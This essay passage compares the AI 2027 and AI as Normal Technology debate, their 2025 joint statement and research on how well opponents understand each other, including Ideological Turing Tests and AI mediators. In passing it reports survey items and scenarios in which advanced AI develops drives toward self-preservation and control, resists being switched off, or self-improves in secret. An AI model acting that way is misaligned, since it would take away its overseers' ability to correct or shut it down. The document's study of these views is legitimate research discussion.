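Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that Alexander had mostly talked past them and that his cruxes were quite different from theirs. They had said little about self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. In their view, building and deploying powerful AI depends on things outside the system, which an AI can't change by improving its own design. They decided against a point-by-point rebuttal because they thought they would probably talk past him too.

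Alexander could have worked this out, since he quoted a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". He answered mainly by arguing for the speed-up. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their essay could have been much more explicit, and add in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If that would change their confidence substantially, self-improvement is a crux for them after all, though a weaker one than for Alexander.

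The two sides came closest to a shared crux when Alexander wrote that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Neither side made much of this point. Narayanan and Kapoor believe such limits will hold. Whether they do depends partly on how persuasive AI can become. Institutions may give way quickly if AI is far better than a trained lobbyist at getting officials to act against their own interests, but if it is no better, the companies may have to wait like everyone else.

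The two sides also read the evidence on adoption in opposite ways. Alexander looks at how many people use AI and how deeply it might affect a decision, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at how often people use it and for what. A professional who consults a chatbot once before a major decision therefore counts for far more by Alexander's measure than by theirs. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but many of these uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day.

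### The request for a scenario of 2035 or 2045

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* authors often asked them what the world would look like in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. The *AI 2027* authors then asked about 2035, 2045, or whatever year Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would have transformed the world, and saw their lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness in their framework.

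The *AI 2027* team saw this as an ordinary request. They had written their own scenario because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and they offered prizes for the best alternatives. They wanted critics to commit to predictions so that people could later see who had been right. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that they aimed to give what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing and whether AI would have the wrong aims, but knew that many of the details were unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of only 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AI has in the story.

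Lifland also explained why a scenario can't just list the most likely event in each month. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, the most likely outcome for every month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52 percent, so a scenario built only from the most likely outcome for each month would probably be too calm.

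Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within the *AI 2027* worldview, in which AI's abilities largely determine what happens, so a writer can project the abilities and work out the rest. They think people and institutions can steer AI towards radically different futures, so they offer their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded.

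*AI as Normal Technology* explains why it offers no scenario. It rejects a fast takeoff and so treats looking further ahead as unnecessary, and it says that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, quoted this passage. He took the gap between industrialisation and electricity as a hint about the essay's timeline and arrived at 50 to 100 years, but he said clearly that this was his own guess.

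The fault here lies more in the text than with its readers. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prediction as well as a prescription and say they are describing the median outcome, so readers can fairly ask when they expect it. They could also be more concrete than they suggested. Two months after refusing to describe 2045, they said they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That forecast rests on their own assumptions and gives readers something to check, though it isn't a scenario.

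Narayanan and Kapoor could also write a scenario as an exercise, without believing in it as a forecast. Lifland said his team tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had time to solve the technical problems even if that took more than two or three months. They couldn't find a realistic way for the United States and China to allow this. Narayanan and Kapoor might learn something similar by describing, year by year, how institutions keep control of AI as it improves. But Lifland and his coauthors had to correct readers who misunderstood the year in the title of *AI 2027*, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor some reason to avoid dates.

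### What "human ability" includes

The dispute about forecasting and persuasion is harder to untangle because both sides used the same words. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI can far outdo people in only a few real-world mental tasks, as it does in chess. In many others, they argued, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and people already make few errors beyond those. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

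In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander agreed that some forecasting errors are unavoidable but saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level, or even that there was such a level. He argued that the best person in a city is usually better than the best person in a village, and that methods also improve. He suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without tools in 2020. He also said that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded them for making the most accurate forecasts possible.

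Narayanan and Kapoor thought Alexander had taken "human ability" to mean what human biology allows, though a section of their essay had argued against that definition. In their view, people are capable because of their tools, including AI, so a better tool raises human ability. They asked whether he thought they were suggesting that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict an election. They also said the limit on forecasting moves, since better polls make better forecasts possible. They argued that being able to calculate more gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. After reading his reply several times, they still couldn't tell exactly where they agreed with him.

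This is a case of substitution, in which the two sides use the same words but make different assumptions. Alexander sees each improvement in method as showing that an earlier ceiling was too low, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as showing that human ability is rising, which they had said was possible.

But Alexander read Narayanan and Kapoor more carefully than they acknowledge. He quoted their words about teams and tools and agreed that they had described the state of the art correctly. Most of his argument was about unusual talent and better methods, and he mentioned the savanna only at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor misdescribed him in turn when they summarised his reply as one about biological limits.

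The prediction's wording also caused some of the trouble. If AI counts as one of people's tools, a team can always match an AI by copying its answer, and the prediction can hardly fail. The words "simple automated tools" seem meant to rule this out, but it's unclear which tools are simple. It's also unclear how large a lead would be meaningful.

Alexander returned to the question in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* By then, AI systems built for forecasting had come close to the best people. On a scale where an average person scores about 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, he put the best AI at about 30, professional superforecasters at 35 and the best human team between 40 and 50. Some of these scores are rough guesses. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that AI would go far beyond top humans and a 30 percent chance that it would level off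 near them.

Daniel Reeves, who had co-written a 2010 study comparing prediction markets with simple statistical models, made the case for levelling off. The markets' errors were only 3 percent smaller than the models' for sports results and 6 percent smaller for film takings. Alexander replied that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues match teams evenly to keep games uncertain. He compared Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In sports, prediction markets had improved on a forecaster who always says 50 percent by 0.04. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where the questions were mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters had improved on it by 0.13.

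Alexander then used three rough comparisons, including one with chess, to estimate how good a forecaster could become, and got scores of 56, 65 and 85. To illustrate these scores, he imagined a prediction market that gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen. The best possible AI would give it 54, 56 or 62 percent on average. If the true limit is near the lowest of these, both sides could claim to have been right. Alexander could say that AI had beaten every human team, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that four percentage points is far smaller than the gap in chess.

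### Whether each view is almost a tautology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, that deployment takes many steps, and that people can intervene at each one. They say many readers find this thesis almost true by definition and then look for a bolder claim behind it. They stated it because believers in superintelligence find a contradictory view just as obvious.

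The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, describes the other side in similar terms. Anyone who believes that AI will do everything people can do, only better, will find it almost tautological that no jobs will be left for people, while anyone who doesn't will find it almost tautological that some will. So theahura thinks the whole debate comes down to whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it has the full human range.

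This describes well how core intuitions feel to the people who hold them, but neither view is a tautology. It is nearly true by definition that AI has effects only when someone uses it, but it doesn't follow that use spreads slowly or that people can stop it in time. In *AI 2027*, the first important use is inside the company that built the AI, where there are few steps at which anyone could intervene. On the other side, people might keep some jobs even if AI could do them better, because the law requires a human or customers prefer one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to continue to control AI systems and decide how to use them.

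A worldview can also seem obvious because people want it to be true. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that this is the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular, and the critic admits to wanting it to be true as well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already shared their view but were starting to doubt themselves because of the hype. These people know a lot about how slowly their own industries change, but like everyone else, they have no experience of AI that improves itself.

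### Whether a middle ground exists

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a position between the two texts risks being an inconsistent mixture. The texts describe different chains of causes, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wholly wrong rather than slightly wrong. They have a point about some mixtures. Nobody can sensibly expect that in 2028 every company will be using AI that does all office work better and more cheaply than people, and that in 2060 people will be better at most office work.

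But their own guide describes a consistent mixture of the two groups' views. It says their economic argument is that better AI won't overcome the barriers to adoption, while their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims. These arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. For example, someone might expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and still think that a single badly controlled system could do enormous damage.

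Other intermediate positions concern timing. *AI 2027* says the jump to AI that outdoes all humans could be five times slower than in its story. If the jump took five years instead of one, institutions would have much more time to respond, though still less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A reader can also be unsure which account is right, and give one a 60 percent chance and the other 40 percent, without mixing their assumptions.

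Narayanan and Kapoor also tell people who want a moderate view that theirs already is one. They expect AI to have profound effects, and think that only Silicon Valley would call them sceptics. Their view is moderate compared with that of people who expect AI to fade away. But that comparison is about how much AI will change the world, and most people looking for a middle ground between these two groups probably want one on how fast the change will happen and how dangerous AI is.

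### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, held a two-day workshop. There, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. Carlini brought together a wider group and wrote a first draft describing their common ground, which the others rewrote several times until it represented their views. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for *AI 2027*, but Alexander did not.

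Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists 11 points of agreement. The first two concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, it won't be a normal technology.

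Both sides also thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous. Despite their different views of the future, they both supported outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

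Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Both sides said that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029. But Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, so he must have thought it only somewhat less likely to arrive before 2029 than after, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought an arrival before 2029 very unlikely. The second point also depends on a condition that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect to be met. They think strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can learn.

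A reader's comment under the statement identified the remaining disagreement well. In *AI 2027* the main bottleneck is what AI can do, and in *AI as Normal Technology* it is everything AI needs from the world around it. The statement mentions both positions but doesn't argue for either. It leaves out the dispute over forecasting and persuasion, and it doesn't say whether governments should slow AI down, which would be the hardest policy question for the two sides to agree on.

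It also fits how Narayanan and Kapoor had said they preferred to argue. Over the previous year they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them, and found these more useful than published rebuttals. In a live conversation, each side can clear up a misunderstanding at once. Because the participants edit the conversation before publishing it, they can also ask questions that might make them look stupid.

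The workshop supports this preference, since in two days of talking the participants found an overlap that had been hard to see in the published exchange. But editing may also remove confusions that would be useful to readers who share them. A written reply has the advantage that readers can compare the quoted passage with the answer, which is how they can tell that Alexander hadn't ignored teams and tools.

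### Restatements and first tests in 2026

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were presenting their view differently. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced a research organisation called STABL and placed its worldview on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They put themselves in the corner where people take both seriously, which they consider neglected. They say people in another corner, including many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, often ignore the bottlenecks because they think superintelligence will remove them.

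That description might not fit *AI 2027*. In its story, the Defense Department adopts AI slowly because of bureaucracy, and Alexander gave reasons why AI companies and governments would get past such obstacles. Alexander and his co-authors take the bottlenecks less seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they don't ignore them.

Self-improvement, barely mentioned in 2025, is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of explosive growth, and they want to test those forecasts. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their first test, AI agents wrote papers on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

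Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors have moved towards prescription. In 2025 they said their scenario aimed only at accuracy and was not a recommendation. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe as a proposal and not a prediction. The plan involves an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project followed it with ideas for domestic regulation of AI companies, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He and his co-authors now write about futures that people could choose, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already said they were doing in their own work.

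The first checks on the *AI 2027* forecasts were mixed. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts to increase its AI contracts significantly in late 2026. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the real department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025. But the authors' median dates for strong AGI moved later between the scenario's publication and the joint statement, from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2031 to 2035 for Lifland, and 2031 to 2033 for Larsen. Part of the change came from improvements to their model rather than from AI progressing more slowly than they had expected.

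The scenario's figures for 2026 will be easier to score once the year is over. They include $35 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI company and 38 gigawatts of electrical power for AI worldwide. The claim that AI would make research 50 percent faster is harder to check, because no company repeats its research without AI for comparison.

The view in "AI as Normal Technology" is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, just as a disappointing product shouldn't persuade anyone of it. That is consistent, but it means that news about AI's abilities can hardly count against their view. Stronger evidence against it would be hospitals, courts and ministries starting to hand over important decisions to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to make them.

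## Surveys and experiments on how well people know an opponent's view

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* writers had read each other's work closely and still misdescribed parts of it. Most people who disagree about AI have read far less of the other side's work. Surveys and experiments give some idea of what they know about the other side, though most of the careful ones concern party politics. These studies also measure different kinds of knowledge. Someone may know an opponent's arguments but not their values, or know both and miss the assumption that makes the arguments convincing.

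### AI researchers and the case for concern

Katja Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers how much of people's concern about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Most of the 118 who answered thought misunderstandings explained a large part of it. Grace also asked what the main misunderstandings were, and 74 people replied.

Grace thought three of the most common kinds of reply expressed a single view. On this view, AI's successes looked impressive, but the examples people saw were a large share of everything it could do, and it often failed at slight variations on them. Even a machine that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious, so human-level AI had to be extremely far away. Grace deferred to the researchers and tentatively moved her own expectations later. Much of the complaint is now out of date, as AI's olympiad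 medals in 2025 show.

Her other reaction has held up better. She had a "weak impression" that AI researchers often take for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, and so assume that anyone who worries about AI expects dangerous AI soon. If she was right, the researchers' own core intuition led them to wrongly attribute a forecast to their opponents. They could then refute that forecast without addressing the real disagreement, which was about how early to start worrying.

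The survey didn't test this guess, because it had no question about what dates researchers thought the worried people had in mind. The question it did include was also vague. As Grace admitted, "people's concerns" covered both the computer scientist Stuart Russell's technical worries and newspaper stories about killer robots. The replies show what researchers believed about the other side's arguments, but they don't show whose arguments the researchers had in mind.

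Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on their own beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

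The respondents rated nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The ratings formed two clusters. People in the "tool" cluster tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the "agent" cluster tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

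These statements come closer to core intuitions than anything else in the survey. Colin would probably agree with the one about switching AI off, and Ruth would not. But many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Of those surveyed, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

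On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always switch AI off, while academics averaged 2.93. The two groups were much closer on whether AI will develop a drive towards self-preservation, at 3.71 and 3.35. With so few safety researchers, these figures are rough, but they suggest the groups may disagree more about whether people could overrule AI than about whether AI will resist them.

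Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for Ruth's idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The survey's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the concept, but this is too low because at least 37 percent knew a little about it.

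### Why familiarity may not cause concern

Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. One such concept was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

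That is possible, but the worry could also come first. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about controlling it and learn the vocabulary than people who think the danger is imaginary. A person's job can also produce both the knowledge and the worry.

By a rough calculation, differences in jobs could explain more than half of the gap between 41 and 15 percent, even if learning about scalable oversight had never changed anyone's mind. Out of every 100 respondents, about 23 knew the concept well or fairly well and about nine were safety researchers. Suppose all nine knew the concept and none of them believed in the off switch. Suppose also that the other 14 who knew it believed in the off switch at the same 41 percent rate as people who didn't know it. About six of the 23, or 25 percent, would then believe in it, which would account for 16 points of the 26-point gap.

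Field's survey included a small experiment to test whether reading a passage changed respondents' concern. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss extinction or human-level AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data could not show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

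The Forecasting Research Institute's study was a much better test of whether unfamiliarity with the literature explains scepticism, and its sceptics hardly changed their views. They were mostly forecasters, so AI researchers might react differently, but the result makes it less likely that most sceptics would change their minds if they knew the literature.

Neither Grace nor Field asked one side to predict the other side's answers. Field measured how well people knew certain terms, which is a poor proxy for how well they knew the arguments. Since 51 percent of respondents thought drives towards self-preservation would emerge and 63 percent barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", some must have accepted roughly the idea while barely knowing its name.

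### Exaggerating the other side's values

Psychologists can measure how well people know their opponents' views by asking them to fill in a questionnaire as a typical opponent would, then comparing the guesses with opponents' actual answers. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, did this with 2,212 American visitors to a research website. Participants answered questions about five moral concerns as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative, and most answered in more than one role.

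Liberals cared more than conservatives about preventing harm and treating people fairly, and conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. People across the political spectrum knew this but greatly exaggerated the differences. On a six-point scale, the two sides differed by an average of 0.57 points, but participants guessed 1.41. Their guess for typical partisans was larger than even the actual difference between people who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative, which was 0.98.

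The largest errors concerned how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. When liberals guessed how relevant fairness was to each side's moral judgments, their guesses for the two sides differed by 2.02 points, three times the real difference of 0.67. Conservatives' guesses differed by 0.99. Liberals were the least accurate group overall, but this may partly reflect who visits such a website, since conservatives who visit it may live among liberals and know them better than most conservatives do.

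Participants also stereotyped their own side. Liberals overestimated how much other liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives overestimated how much other conservatives care about loyalty, authority and purity. If the judges in an Ideological Turing Test have a similarly exaggerated picture of their own side, an impostor who plays to the stereotype could seem more genuine than a real member.

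Graham and colleagues measured how well people know their opponents' values, and the AI dispute seems to come less from values than from forecasts. Their percentages therefore don't apply to it, but the pattern might, because people probably base their picture of a "typical doomer" or a "typical sceptic" on the loudest examples. Researchers could test this by asking each side to answer Field's nine statements as the other side would. The answers would show how well each side knows something close to the other's core intuitions, which none of these studies measured.

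### Passing for an opponent

Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) ran an early form of the Ideological Turing Test during the Vietnam War, as Caplan recounts in *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* (Bet On It). They asked students who supported or opposed the war to write statements that each side would endorse. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements meant to represent their own view when the other side had written them.

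A much larger British experiment had a more encouraging result. For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people who took opposite sides on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Each wrote three reasons that their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written in imitation of an opponent passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason from their own side.

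By this standard, about 54 percent of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism. Neither side of any dispute did clearly better than the other. Brand and colleagues found this encouraging, but they left open whether the results were a surprising success or a surprising failure. Some real supporters' reasons would also fail, since some must fall below their own side's average.

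The pass mark also depends on how much people like their own side's reasons. Non-vegans gave reasons for not being vegan an average rating of 4.49 out of 7. Brand and colleagues rounded such averages to the nearest whole number, which here is 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan could therefore pass as a non-vegan with a reason that left non-vegans indifferent. When the researchers required agreement instead, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71 to 32 percent, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71.

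The researchers had also edited the imitations, putting them in the first person and removing insults. For example, a remark about "idiots" who expect a vaccine to make them magnetic became a plain statement of that expectation. This was reasonable because the test was about content, but in a real conversation the insult would reveal that the speaker didn't hold the view.

People who passed judged their opponents less harshly, though the difference was sometimes very small. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. Brand and colleagues suggest that such people may become more isolated from the other side, or that the amount of exposure is a poor measure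 of its quality.

An American experiment gave writers a harder task, and they still passed. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that 902 people wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with half of them pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 people earned money for telling real statements from fake ones. They did no better than chance, even when the writer claimed to belong to their own party. Strong partisans were as good as moderates at both writing and judging.

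In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health care law, to describe the most common arguments on each side, and found that they had only a limited ability to imitate their opponents. More politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments but no better at describing the other side's.

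The two American results are more similar than they seem, because in both the imitations differed from the real statements in ways that people mostly missed. Yeomans's participants had trouble telling real arguments from imitations, but he detected the differences with software that analyses language. In the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, one statistical model identified about 70 percent of the statements correctly, while human readers identified 50 percent.

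Yeomans also found that imitations were generally less extreme than real arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics did something similar when they summarised the case for concern partly as a call for precaution against unlikely dangers. People may exaggerate an opponent's position when they fill in a questionnaire but soften it when they have to argue for it, perhaps because they choose reasons they would find persuasive themselves.

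All these tests measure knowledge of arguments, mostly common ones. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what an opponent might say, not what the best reason was. People would probably do worse on a similar test about AI, because nearly everyone in Britain has heard the usual reasons for and against Brexit, while many of the experts in Field's study barely knew a central concept of AI safety. A reader of the Experimental History post objected that anyone can write a paragraph, and that a proper test would let judges ask the writer why they believe it.

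People may have a social reason not to learn an opponent's view. Stafford, one of the British researchers, describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler (2024) in *The costs of being open-minded*. American adults read about people who had taken steps to learn about an opposing view, and in most versions of the experiment, the participants thought less of those people for it.

### What changes after a correction

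If people misjudge their opponents, correcting the mistake might make them friendlier, change their own position, or do neither. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and dozens of co-authors, 2024) reports the results of the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which looked for ways to improve relations between Democrats and Republicans. Academics and campaigners submitted 252 ideas, and the researchers tested 25 of them on 32,059 Americans in an online survey.

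Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced hostility towards the other party, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The two effects were weakly correlated across treatments (0.25), though academics who forecast the results had expected about 0.46. One message told people that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It reduced hostility by 10.2 points but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices.

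The treatment that most reduced undemocratic attitudes corrected a misperception about the other party. Participants guessed how many people in that party supported undemocratic actions, then learned that the real number was quite low. Their own support for such actions fell by 5.8 points. People may have been willing to break the rules partly because they expected the other side to break them first. If so, the mistaken belief about opponents was a crux for their own attitude, so correcting it changed the attitude.

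A similar correction in the AI dispute would change some opinions but not others. If Ruth wants the government to close Colin's company because she thinks its engineers don't care whether people survive, learning that they do care could change her mind about the company. It shouldn't change her estimate of the risk, which depends on what the engineers can control, not how they feel.

Two other treatments came closer to explaining an opponent's intuitions, but had little effect. In one, participants read how someone's views had grown out of personal suffering. Republicans, for example, read about a person who opposed guns after a friend's murder. Reading these accounts reduced hostility by 2.1 points. In the other, participants imagined how they would answer political questions if they had been born into different circumstances, which reduced hostility by 1.8 points. A video of people with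 opposing views getting on well reduced it by 10.5 points. Showing people likeable opponents seems to reduce hostility more than explaining where opponents' views come from.

Most effects had shrunk a great deal two weeks later. Treatments that had worked at first kept about a third of their original effect on hostility and about 7 percent of their original effect on support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone changed their position on an issue such as guns or immigration, so the challenge shows that liking opponents is separate from some political attitudes, but not that it is separate from agreeing with them.

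A smaller and newer experiment, *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), measured both liking and agreement. It had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite side of a divisive issue, either in writing or in a debate. Arguing the opposite side reduced hostility and moved people's own positions. Among those who wrote, hostility fell sharply but had returned about two weeks later, while the change of position lasted. Among those who debated, both changes lasted.

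People in the writing group still agreed more with their opponents after they had gone back to disliking them. Their changed positions don't show that they had understood their opponents, because people can persuade themselves with reasons they have just made up. The comparison between writing and debate also needs repeating, because each of the four conditions had about 50 people. But if it holds, it supports both Ngo's suggestion about inhabiting an opponent's view and the worry that doing so could mislead people.

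### AI systems as mediators

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a group write their opinions on a social or political question, and the system drafts statements they might all accept. The members then criticise a draft, and the system revises it. In the project, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas sharing opinions alone did not bring people closer.

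That last comparison suggests that stating views to one another isn't enough, at least for ordinary opinions on public questions. But the experiment measured agreement, not knowledge of the other side, and a statement that everyone accepts may leave out the assumption that divides them. Ruth and Colin could both sign a statement that powerful AI "should remain under human control", though Ruth would mean that nobody should build it yet and Colin would mean that engineers should keep improving it in the usual way. A mediator looking for core intuitions would need to draft statements that only one side accepts.

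There is also little other evidence. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, points out that researchers have speculated a great deal about AI mediation systems but have rarely tested how well they work.

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together two camps of psychologists who disagreed about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate it, and the camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. To sharpen the dispute, the project used language models to extract each camp's claims from its writing, identify the central disagreements and propose experiments. The researchers improved the designs, preregistered their plans and ran two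 experiments.

People overestimated more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the two sides barely converged. The obvious difference is that the psychologists could get an answer from their experiments without waiting years.

Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their project with one run without AI, so the language models may have contributed little to the convergence. The models worked on the camps' arguments and could easily have missed an assumption that neither camp had written down. Using models to sort claims would still be useful in the AI dispute, where Sotala had to sort Hanson's and Yudkowsky's by hand. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial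 observer. That would be harder in an argument about AI risk, because the companies that make the leading models have a stake in the answer.

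## Whether intuitions must be stated before a disagreement can be settled

The forecasters who spent eight weeks summarising each other's arguments about AI risk barely changed their minds, so knowing an opponent's case isn't enough to end a disagreement, though it could still be necessary. One simple argument is that opponents must at least state their core intuitions before they can settle anything, but whether it works depends on what "settle" means.

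Ruth and Colin disagree about whether people will keep control of AI. They could settle the disagreement by coming to hold the same view, or events could settle it for them. They could agree on what to do, such as whether a government should audit AI companies, and leave the question itself open. Or they could go on disagreeing while listeners get an accurate picture of what each of them believes and why.

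### The argument and its premises

The argument fits best when Ruth and Colin hope to reach the same view by reasoning. It has three premises:

1. Ruth and Colin disagree because their core intuitions differ.
2. They can reason their way to agreement only by dealing with the source of the disagreement.
3. They can't deal with an intuition that neither of them has stated.

If all three are true, Ruth and Colin have to state their intuitions before they can agree, but stating them may not be enough.

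Disagreements can also come from group loyalty. If Colin would lose his friends at work by admitting that AI frightened him, he and Ruth could discuss boilers for years without discussing the reason he disagrees. Trust in other people's judgment can be another source. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, each group expected to learn most by 2030 from whether people it already trusted had changed their minds.

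A belief can also rest on many small considerations. Suppose Ruth and Colin both start at even odds of disaster and look at the same ten pieces of evidence. Ruth thinks each piece multiplies the odds by 1.2, and Colin thinks each divides them by 1.2. Ruth ends at 86 percent and Colin at 14, although they differ only a little about each piece. If Colin won Ruth over completely on one piece, she would drop only to 81 percent.

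But if Ruth and Colin had judged each of the ten items separately, it would be a strange coincidence for Ruth to find them all slightly alarming and Colin to find them all slightly reassuring. More likely, some assumption affects all their judgments, such as Colin's belief that new machines misbehave in testing and then improve. If Ruth came to share it, she could drop by 72 points at once. So a core intuition lies behind this kind of disagreement only if the small differences have a common source.

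### Double crux

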